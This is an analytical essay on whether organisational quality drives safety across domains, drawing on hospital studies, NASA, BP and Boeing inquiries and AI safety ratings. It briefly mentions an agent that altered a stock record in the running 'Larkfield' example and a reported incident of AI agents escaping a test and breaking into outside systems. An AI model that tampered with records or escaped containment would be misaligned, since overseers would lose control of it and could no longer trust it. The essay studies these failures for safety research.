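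Researchers in other industries usually study safety climate, meaning workers' shared impressions of how much their organisation values safety. *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), compared the influence of workers' own characteristics with that of their surroundings. The safety climate of the work group had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than any other factor in the analysis. This is evidence that culture matters, though perhaps the culture of teams rather than of whole companies.

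Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that measured safety climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. They found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate still had some predictive value, but a survey that asks about culture and past accidents at the same time will tend to exaggerate the effect of culture on accidents.

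Injuries are also only one kind of result. A company can prevent falls and cuts without preventing explosions, as happened at the Texas City oil refinery in 2005. Safety climate surveys would be better evidence of a common cause if they predicted several unrelated hazards, which the nuclear study partly tested.

### Genesis Health System and the time reform takes

If institutional quality is a common cause, improving it should reduce several kinds of harm. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, found an apparent example at Genesis Health System, a provider with five hospitals in Iowa. Genesis adopted practices from research on high reliability organisations, such as paying close attention to near misses and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do.

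Arnold's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) describes a report in which serious safety events at Genesis fell to zero over nine years. The report counts an event as serious if staff depart from the standard of care and the patient suffers more than minor temporary harm. Arnold later used the report's graph to argue that becoming reliable takes many years of comprehensive effort. An AI company that expects to build dangerous systems within a decade should therefore begin now.

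The count at Genesis depends on people reporting what went wrong. A risk specialist reviews each report and asks the chief medical officer for an investigation if a patient may have been harmed. Nurses and other staff are trained to report, but doctors have no formal training and usually tell a nurse, who enters the report. A fall in the count could therefore mean that fewer patients were harmed, that staff reported less, or that reviewers became less likely to classify an event as serious.

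Arnold recognises much of this. He found a fall to zero hard to believe and noted that the definition depends on what the hospital considers standard care. He later assumed that the graph was "exaggerated and confused", but still thought it suggested a minimum time for such a change.

Even that is doubtful, because one slow reform doesn't show that a faster one is impossible, and much of the benefit may come early. British Airways seemed to improve greatly within two years. The Genesis figure is also a single total, like the airline's, so a large improvement in one kind of harm could account for most of the decline.

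A better test would introduce the same programme at some organisations and not others, preferably chosen at random, and track several hazards at each. If hazards the programme didn't cover also fell, a change in the institution as a whole would be the likely cause. Genesis has no comparison group and no separate figures for each hazard, so its evidence about causation is much weaker than the hospital studies' evidence about correlation.

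### How far the results apply to AI developers

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so the hospital studies would be almost impossible to repeat with AI developers. Researchers would need about 60 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35. With ten, they could not rule out chance unless the correlation was above about 0.63. Failing to find clustering among AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and one unusually good or bad company among so few could easily produce a large correlation.

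More ratings won't necessarily help, because raters may be measuring different things. Hospital raters can disagree even though they have millions of patient records to work from. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compared the ratings of 469 hospitals that *US News & World Report* had ranked. Two other rating systems, Leapfrog and the government's Hospital Compare, disagreed about 62% of them and disagreed severely about 20%. According to *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, this disagreement is unsurprising because Leapfrog concentrates on patient safety, while *US News* gives weight to deaths and to a hospital's reputation among doctors.

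Hospitals also know much more than AI developers about what they should be doing. A well-organised hospital can give every heart attack patient aspirin because doctors already know that it helps. AI developers have comparable rules for parts of containment but not for AI behaviour in new situations, so the hospital correlations may be too high an estimate for subproblems that involve new situations.

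A hospital's mistakes also show up fairly quickly in its patients. Arnold makes the same point about power plants and air traffic control, where staff repeat roughly the same work and an error soon has visible effects. He suspects that AI development is more like designing new aircraft or doing dangerous biological research. A developer that is bad at detecting misalignment might go years without an obvious failure, so it would have less chance to learn and outsiders would have less to measure.

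Successes and failures may cluster more within AI developers than within hospitals, because an AI company's teams often work on the same model for the same launch date, while a hospital's heart and lung specialists can work for years with little contact. If Larkfield's managers shorten the schedule, the graders, testers and security engineers all lose time at once. Dimick and colleagues' explanation for surgery would then apply more strongly, because the same people would handle almost everything at Larkfield.

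Any pattern researchers found might not last. Horwitz and colleagues could combine three years of deaths because hospitals change slowly enough that old results still describe current care. An AI developer may replace its model, its training methods and half its safety staff in that time, so three years of results would mostly describe the company as it used to be.

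## Accident inquiries in spaceflight, oil refining and aviation

Hospital statistics show that some results move together, but they reveal little about how managers brought that about. Accident inquiries reveal more about how management affects results, because investigators read an organisation's internal records, question its staff and trace the decisions that led to a disaster. But investigators usually study only one organisation, chosen because it failed.

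### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, and the seven astronauts aboard each, to technically unrelated faults. On a cold morning in January 1986, hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit a wing, and the damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return to Earth.

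The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" and that NASA had never fixed the institutional failings behind the loss of Challenger. Its main evidence is that NASA had for years treated the technical faults involved in the two accidents in almost the same way.

The shuttle's design specifications allowed neither O-ring erosion nor foam strikes. After the first incident of each kind, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. Later incidents seemed to confirm that the design was behaving as expected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied Challenger, calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because it has not led to disaster.

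NASA's official ratings changed accordingly. It moved the booster joint from its most critical category to one for parts with a backup, and closed the problem in its tracking system a month before Challenger's launch. When a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than "in-flight anomaly", the label they had given each earlier loss of foam from the same part of the tank. They set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's.

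NASA also failed to run the tests that would have revealed each danger. After a very cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded one O-ring and reached its backup. They put off collecting data on temperature, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to recur. Before the Columbia accident, nobody at NASA had tested what this foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. NASA then cut safety staff to save money, as it had before Challenger. One person held at least three safety jobs at once, and the remaining safety engineers depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to supervise.

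According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*, NASA officials rejected the comparison between the two accidents, arguing that since Challenger even junior employees could halt a launch by raising a concern. They had told the board something similar, but the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* rejects this picture as unrealistic. Anyone who judged NASA by its stated policy would have rated its internal safety authority highly.

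This is good evidence of a shared institutional cause. Tight budgets, launch schedules and weak safety staff affected two unrelated pieces of engineering 17 years apart. But NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, to correct faults such as wiring malfunctions that could clearly destroy a shuttle. Foam and O-rings got less attention because managers thought of them as minor, familiar problems. A shared cause like this would affect some of a company's problems much more than others. At Larkfield, it might lead staff to ignore the altered stock record, which did no visible harm, but still fix a fault that shut down the agent.

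The board also held the White House and Congress partly responsible, because they accepted ambitious plans and then limited the funding. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

The flight record doesn't show whether the reforms after Challenger helped. In 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. The shuttle flew 87 successful missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, compared with 24 before Challenger. But NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through Columbia, and if the reforms had changed nothing and every flight had carried that average risk, at least 87 successes would still follow the first loss about 21% of the time.

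The board's analysis is also not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The downgraded ratings and staff cuts are still evidence, but a different author might have organised them around a different idea.

### Texas City

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid came out of a stack, formed a cloud of vapour and ignited. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board had already urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP formed and funded a panel, usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James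 Baker.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. The panel found that BP had greatly improved its personal safety and had a relatively effective system for managing it. But BP's managers had taken the drop in injury rates as a sign that they were also controlling process hazards well.

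At Texas City, the number of incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, which should have worried BP's managers. Yet BP's 2005 safety report for its refining business tracked eight measures, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment. Three incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 had already shown that injury rates were a poor guide to process risk.

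Injury rates are a poor measure of explosion risk because explosions are too rare to affect them much, and because preventing explosions takes different precautions from preventing everyday injuries. Holding a handrail prevents falls but does nothing about a corroded pipe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged safety by the number of offensive answers, which are common and easy to count. Even if that number fell steadily, the company would learn little about whether an agent could escape its test environment.

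Texas City is a counterexample to the idea that an organisation's attitude to safety carries over from one hazard to another. BP cared enough about safety to set targets and meet some of them, but the refinery's business plans contained projects to reduce injuries and none to reduce process risks systematically. This seems to fit the limited-attention model, but the cause may have been BP's choice of measures rather than a shortage of attention. The panel observed that companies typically manage what they measure. BP might have neglected the same hazards even with twice as many safety staff if it had kept the same measures.

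Failings within process safety, however, did tend to occur together. The panel found weaknesses in hazard analysis, inspections, training, audits and the investigation of near misses. Each of BP's five American refineries had its own safety culture, and the culture at Cherry Point in Washington State was far more open and trusting than the one at Texas City. But the panel found staff at all five tolerating serious departures from safe practice. The quality of BP's work seems to have carried over between tasks that managers thought of as one subject, but not to tasks outside it.

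The panel may have exaggerated this clustering, because it concentrated on deficiencies and its technical consultants moved on to another area once they had found a deficiency. But the consultants' visits also revealed problems that were missing from BP's records. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections between 2000 and 2005, but the consultants found several overdue vessel inspections and many overdue pipe inspections. An AI company's own count of unresolved safety problems could be equally misleading.

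The Baker panel didn't investigate the cause of the explosion, and it didn't have enough information to say whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety. The Chemical Safety Board did blame cost-cutting, according to PBS's *Cost-Cutting Led to BP Refinery Fire, Report Concludes*. Regulators had also focused their inspections on sites with high injury rates, and they made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The Baker panel thought other refining companies relied too much on injury rates as well. If so, the mistake was partly the industry's and can't explain why one company would do worse than its rivals.

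### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor was giving it false readings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the crashes to competition with Airbus, drawing on a congressional investigation and other accounts.

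When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing decided to modify the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and airlines would not have to pay to train pilots in simulators. But the modified aircraft needed larger engines, which changed how it handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

The same commercial pressure affected design, testing and disclosure. Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft as development went on and made it rely on a single sensor, so one fault could activate it. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing suppressed many safety activities in testing. The company argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing also failed to tell pilots about those differences.

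External checks were weak too. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Barkett and colleagues report that, according to the congressional investigation, FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

This case is the most like Larkfield's of the three, because one pressure harmed different kinds of work on one product. But the failures also made one another more likely or more dangerous. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, so it had a reason to say little about a system that might require it. Giving MCAS more power made it more dangerous that the system relied on one sensor and that pilots didn't understand it. The failures could be connected in these ways even at an otherwise excellent company that made one bad commitment.

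To distinguish a bad decision from a bad institution, investigators could examine parts of the MAX unrelated to MCAS or pilot training. If Boeing's work on those parts was just as poor, the company's general quality would be the better explanation, but if the work was good, the commitment would be. The distinction matters for prediction, because a company that damages one product by promising an impossible launch date might do well on the next.

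### Applying the cases to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting towards disaster as NASA and Boeing did. They identify four mechanisms from those cases and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and they think all four now operate together in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
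|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles to release |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next easier to approve | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, where the division of work keeps information from people who could act on it | Three Mile Island's operators handled minor faults informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not influence release decisions |
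| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did certification work for the regulator | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

These mechanisms don't require anyone to be malicious or to knowingly risk lives. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of them in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They acknowledge that their evidence about AI is only consistent with normalization. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could happen at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

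The analogy is weakest where AI companies have no clear rule to depart from. NASA's specifications ruled out foam strikes, so investigators could later identify each one that staff had excused. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in a new technology, whatever companies do tends to become the standard. An adequate standard may therefore never have existed, in which case no one can measure drift from it. If Larkfield had written down that its agent must never alter a stock record, dropping the anomaly would have been a visible departure from that rule.

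The argument also supports a cause shared across the industry more than one that varies between developers, because competition and weak regulation affect every leading AI company. Developers could still differ in how well information travels within them and how much their managers trust past success, but the paper doesn't compare them on either.

Barkett and colleagues say that in all three accidents they studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers overruled them. But in their own account of Three Mile Island, the relevant information never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act. Booster engineers had left a record of growing concern before Challenger, but the Columbia board found no similar record about foam. Internal safety authority would help where managers overrule a warning, but much less where staff no longer see anything to warn about.

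The paper also claims that organisations can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. That may describe NASA's reviews, but the Texas City refinery had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004, which is ordinary neglect. The paper cites the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into outside systems, as evidence that the danger in AI is already real. The escape shows weak containment, but it would show normalization only if staff had grown used to earlier warnings.

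Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would examine successive versions of each company's safety policy and note when the rules changed. If normalization is the cause, policies should become more permissive and the changes should follow competitors' actions, whereas if companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. Comparing companies would also show whether some resist the pressure better than others. But a company may relax a rule for a good reason, so researchers would have to judge the reason for each change, preferably without knowing which company made it.

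### Reforms with unexpected effects

Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about the benefits of better institutions than a simple common-cause account, which predicts improvement in everything institutional quality affects. They recommend senior posts for safety staff, incentives for relentlessly critical employees and honest reviews after near misses, but they insist that such measures can reduce risk but never eliminate it. They also warn that organisations may perform safety rituals without checking whether the rituals make anything safer.

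NASA's reforms after Challenger show how sensible measures can go wrong. NASA began to separate familiar anomalies from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar would get more attention, but foam strikes were familiar by then, so they got less. NASA also required everyone responsible for a launch to sign an approval, and the Columbia board thought that this consensus in effect left nobody accountable.

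BP's headquarters overloaded refinery staff with well-intentioned programmes, which the Baker panel thought might have made process safety worse. An AI company that responded to an incident with a dozen new reviews could similarly take time from the engineers responsible for closing its open routes to the internet.

The Columbia board wanted a more fundamental change, an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant exceptions to technical standards. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. This is close to the strongest form of internal safety authority.

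### Limits of accident inquiries

Investigators find schedule pressure and tolerated faults in almost every disaster, but they might find them in almost every successful organisation too. Suppose 90% of organisations that run dangerous technology have both. If these conditions had no effect, investigators would find them in 90% of disasters. If they doubled the risk of disaster, investigators would find them in about 95%. It would take well over 200 inquiries to tell these two cases apart. Comparing organisations that had accidents with those that didn't could be far more informative.

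The Columbia board measured NASA against principles of high reliability and drew on the US Navy's submarine programme, but choosing a model for its good record again means judging quality by results. The Baker panel's comparison of five BP refineries is better, because it chose them for their owner rather than their safety records. All five had serious cultural problems, but only Texas City had the explosion that prompted the review. Texas City also had many more leaks than the others, which fits the idea that worse management leads to worse accidents, though the counts don't adjust for refinery size.

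Hindsight is harder to remove. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Challenger investigator, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that a player knows death may be imminent, while NASA's staff made decisions that seemed right one launch at a time. Every flight produced many anomalies, and the investigators already knew which one had mattered. A fairer test of NASA's judgment would be to count how often it downgraded a fault that later proved harmless. If it did so hundreds of times, two fatal mistakes would be weaker evidence about its culture.

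Investigators also work backwards from the accident, so they learn most about the teams whose work contributed to it. A department that did its job well may hardly appear in their report. This makes failures look more concentrated in one organisation than they are. The Baker panel partly avoided this by reviewing process safety as a whole.

The inquiries are not independent of one another. Two members of the Baker panel, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and the psychologist Douglas Wiegmann, had been consultants on the Columbia accident, and a third, Admiral Frank Bowman, had testified to Congress about it. Kroll and colleagues rely heavily on Leveson's work, while Barkett and colleagues rely on Vaughan's. These authors' agreement that culture was to blame is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had started with different theories.

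## Expert ratings of AI developers across safety domains

Ratings of AI developers cover several companies, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they test more directly than accident inquiries whether success in one area of safety goes with success in others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine companies in six domains:

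- Risk assessment: how thoroughly a company tests its main models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current harms: how the models score on public safety tests, how well their safeguards hold up, and the company's record on incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks.
- Existential safety: its plans and research for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
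- Governance and accountability: whether its legal structure puts safety before profit, and how it treats whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: what it discloses about its models, risks and incidents, and how it responds to proposed regulation.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June, and five of the nine companies answered the survey. Seven experts, mostly academics, then graded the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

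The scale runs from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), with B worth 3, C worth 2 and D worth 1. A plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The table gives the Summer 2026 grades, with those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in brackets.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
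|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (B) | B− (C+) | B− (C+) | D+ (D) | B (B−) | B+ (A−) | 2.66 (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C+ (B) | C (C−) | C+ (C+) | D+ (D) | C (C+) | B− (B) | 2.28 (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (C+) | C (C) | C (C+) | D (D) | C− (C−) | B− (C) | 2.01 (2.08) |
| Meta | D+ (D) | D− (D+) | C− (D+) | F (F) | D+ (D) | D+ (D−) | 1.32 (1.10) |
| Z.ai | F (D+) | C− (D) | D− (D−) | F (F) | F (D) | D (C−) | 0.88 (1.12) |
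| Alibaba Cloud | F (D) | C− (D+) | D− (F) | F (F) | D− (D+) | D (D+) | 0.87 (0.98) |
| xAI | D− (D) | F (F) | D (D+) | F (F) | F (D) | D (C) | 0.65 (1.17) |
| DeepSeek | F (D) | D− (D+) | F (F) | F (F) | F (D) | D− (C−) | 0.47 (1.02) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

### Whether the domains go together

A rank correlation measures how closely the companies' order in one domain matches their order in another. With nine companies, it has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

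Take risk assessment and current harms. Companies with equal grades share the average of the places they occupy. In the order of the table, the ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4, 7.5, 7.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.5 for risk assessment, and 1, 2.5, 2.5, 6.5, 4.5, 4.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 8.5 for current harms. The average rank is 5. Multiplying each company's two distances from 5 and adding up the results gives 35.5. The squared distances add up to 53 for risk assessment and 58 for current harms, so the correlation is:

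35.5/√(53 × 58) = 0.64

The same calculation for every pair of domains in Summer 2026 gives these results:

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 0.64 | | | | |
| Safety frameworks | 0.95 | 0.74 | | | |
| Existential safety | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | | |
| Governance | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | |
| Information sharing | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

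Fourteen of the 15 correlations exceed 0.7, and the average is 0.85. For Winter 2025, with eight companies, the average is 0.78. Both averages are far higher than the correlations of 0.27 to 0.41 between hospitals' death rates for different conditions.

We can also test for a company-wide factor by splitting the variation in the grades into parts. The 54 grades for Summer 2026 average 1.08 points, and their squared distances from this average add up to 52.41. Replacing every grade with its company's average gives a sum of 38.53, so differences between companies account for 74% of the variation. Replacing every grade with its domain's average instead gives 7.35, so differences between domains account for 14%. The remaining 6.53, or 12%, comes from companies doing better or worse in particular domains than their general level would suggest. If no company were generally better than another,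 companies would appear to account for about 14% by chance.

The letter grades slightly exaggerate the differences, because an F counts as zero even when the underlying score can be slightly positive. Mistral's letter grades average 0.12 points, but its published overall score is 0.33. Using the published scores would reduce the company part by about a tenth.

In Winter 2025, differences between companies accounted for 53% of the variation in grades and differences between domains for 31%, leaving 16% that neither explained. Among the eight companies in both editions, the company share rose from 53% to 71%, so the addition of Mistral explains little of the increase. The three leaders' grades totaled 39.6 points in both editions, while the total for the other five fell from 26.2 to 17.9.

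### One large gap

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the same order in both editions. In Summer 2026, the gap between these three and the other six accounted for 88% of the variation between companies. The nine companies therefore provide less evidence than they seem to, because anything the three leaders have in common could explain most of the pattern. Money alone is unlikely to explain it, since Meta is one of the world's richest companies and its overall score was half Anthropic's.

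Among the other six companies, the domains are much less closely related. All six got an F for existential safety. Across the remaining five domains, the rank correlations average 0.48, and with only six companies a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. Current harms hardly correlates with the other four domains, averaging 0.10. This fits poorly with the claim about developers, because the Future of Life Institute describes current harms as the domain that covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F for risk assessment and a C− for current harms, while Meta got a higher grade than both for risk assessment and a lower one for current harms.

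The order of the weaker companies also changed quickly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. For the five weaker companies in both editions, the correlation between the two overall rankings is only 0.1. Their Winter scores all lay between 0.98 and 1.17, so small changes could reorder them. These five may never have differed much, and their changing ranks provide no evidence of a lasting difference in quality.

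The leaders also have different strengths. Anthropic came first overall and in five domains, but OpenAI came first in risk assessment, where reviewers credited it with testing for a broader set of risks. Its lead was small, and all three leaders got a C+ in that domain.

No company scored above a D on existential safety in Winter 2025 or above a D+ in Summer 2026. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. The leaders' average advantage over the other six was 1.2 points on existential safety, compared with 2.0 on risk assessment. The logistic model predicts a smaller gap when a problem is very hard for everyone, but a weakness shared by the whole industry would also explain the smaller gap.

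### Scores for written safety policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines a single domain in much more detail. It scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

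The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Governance includes culture, whose score covers leadership's stated commitment to managing risk, habits such as safety drills, and protection for staff who raise concerns.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Culture |
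|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 32% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 58% |
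| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

Differences between companies account for 63% of the variation in the four main scores, differences between the groups of criteria for 6%, and the remainder for 31%. This split looks similar to the Index's, but with only four scores per company, companies would account for about 23% by chance alone. The rank correlations between the scores are much weaker than in the Index, averaging 0.51. With 12 companies, a correlation has to be about 0.59 to stand out from chance, and only two of the six do, identification with analysis (0.92) and treatment with governance (0.66). The other four are between 0.27 and 0.45. So a company that describes risks well in its framework doesn't necessarily explain well what it would do about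 them.

Scores for culture correlate only weakly with scores for identification (0.33), analysis (0.22) and treatment (0.32). xAI has the second-highest score for culture and the lowest for treatment. Meta has the lowest score for culture but comes fourth overall.

The scores also bear on whether the properties that make up institutional quality rise and fall together. One criterion is whether a company commits to halting development if its safeguards are inadequate, which is a written form of willingness to delay. Another set of criteria covers risk officers, committees and staff who can advise or challenge management, which is a weak form of internal safety authority. Scores for the halting commitment correlate at 0.40 with scores for internal authority and at 0.48 with scores for culture, and internal authority correlates with culture at 0.30. All three correlations are positive, as they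 would be if these properties rose and fell together, but none is high enough to rule out chance.

No company has the best policy on everything. Anthropic has the highest total, at 34%, but combining the best score on each criterion gives 54%. Some of this gap would arise by chance in any group of 12 companies. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. For example, G42 is the only company with a fully described management committee for AI risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies under less pressure to carry out their commitments may find it easier to publish ambitious ones.

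### Reasons the correlations may be too high

The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let a general impression of an organisation influence the score for each separate quality. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company may read ambiguous passages about both its testing and its governance generously. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the effect of one person's prejudice, but not of a reputation they all believe in. Six of the seven reviewers for Summer 2026 had also graded the companies for Winter 2025, so the leaders may have kept their positions partly because the reviewers kept their earlier opinions.

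A simple model shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a company's true quality in one domain correlates at r with its true quality in another, and reviewers add the same general impression to both. The correlation between the grades will then be:

(r + h)/(1 + h)

Here h is the variance of the impressions across companies, divided by the variance of true quality. Suppose the true correlation is 0.35, which is in the range found for hospital death rates. If impressions vary as much as true quality does (h = 1), the grades will correlate at 0.68. For the grades to correlate at 0.85, h would have to be 3.3, meaning that impressions spread out about 1.8 times as widely as true quality. The halo effect alone seems unlikely to be that large, but anything else that raises or lowers all of a company's grades would also add to h.

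Because different reviewers grade different domains, the Future of Life Institute could check for a halo effect by testing whether grades from the same person correlate more strongly than grades from different people. Outsiders can't do this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but the study of safety frameworks allows a rough version of the test. One researcher initially scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another initially scored governance. The average correlation is 0.60 between scores initially given by the same researcher and 0.42 between scores initially given by different researchers. A halo effect would produce this kind of gap, but two more researchers reviewed all the scores, and identification and analysis may be closely related because they cover similar work.

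Disclosure is probably a larger problem than the halo effect. Reviewers can give credit only for what they can see, and the Future of Life Institute admits it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety work. An open company can therefore get higher grades in every domain than a secretive competitor that works just as carefully. Meta and xAI show how this could happen. xAI answered the survey for Winter 2025 but not for Summer 2026, and its grades fell in all four domains where it didn't already have an F. Meta did the opposite, and its grades rose in four of six domains. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, since Meta had also done more testing. But the survey supplied evidence for several domains, and answering it is itself one of the indicators for information sharing.

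Some domains also overlap. Safety frameworks and information sharing have the highest correlation in the Index, at 0.98, and companies earn credit in both by publishing documents. The four companies without a published framework got some credit in the frameworks domain just for signing commitments, which also count towards information sharing. Much of the correlation would exist even if companies did not differ in their attitudes to safety.

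Differences in national regulation also make the ratings harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It adds that Chinese firms may make fewer voluntary commitments because their regulators have different expectations. Grades that reward voluntary commitments could therefore reflect differences between countries as well as between companies.

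The two sets of ratings aren't fully independent of each other either. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates companies' frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on its evidence, though the Index's own panel decides the grades. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

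Ratings of AI developers can disagree sharply, as hospital ratings do. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, while other ratings also count research and reports on individual models.

### Stated practices and solved problems

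Neither rating measures whether a company has solved any of the five alignment subproblems. Larkfield would earn credit for transparency by publishing the rules for its purchasing agent, even if they didn't cover a supplier who lies. It could describe its tests for dangerous abilities in detail without learning why the agent altered a stock record. It could also score well for its containment policy even if the agent still had a route to real suppliers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works.

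Companies don't always do what their policies say. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model's capabilities and safety. Reviewers for the Index found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They criticised Meta, for example, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging it. Reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

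xAI's high score for culture is a good example of the difference between words and practice. It rests largely on promises to protect whistleblowers, statements that AI is dangerous and a plan that xAI might survey its employees about future developments. The Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The weak correlations between culture and the other scores are therefore poor evidence against the claim about developers, since a company's written account of its culture may have little to do with how its staff behave.

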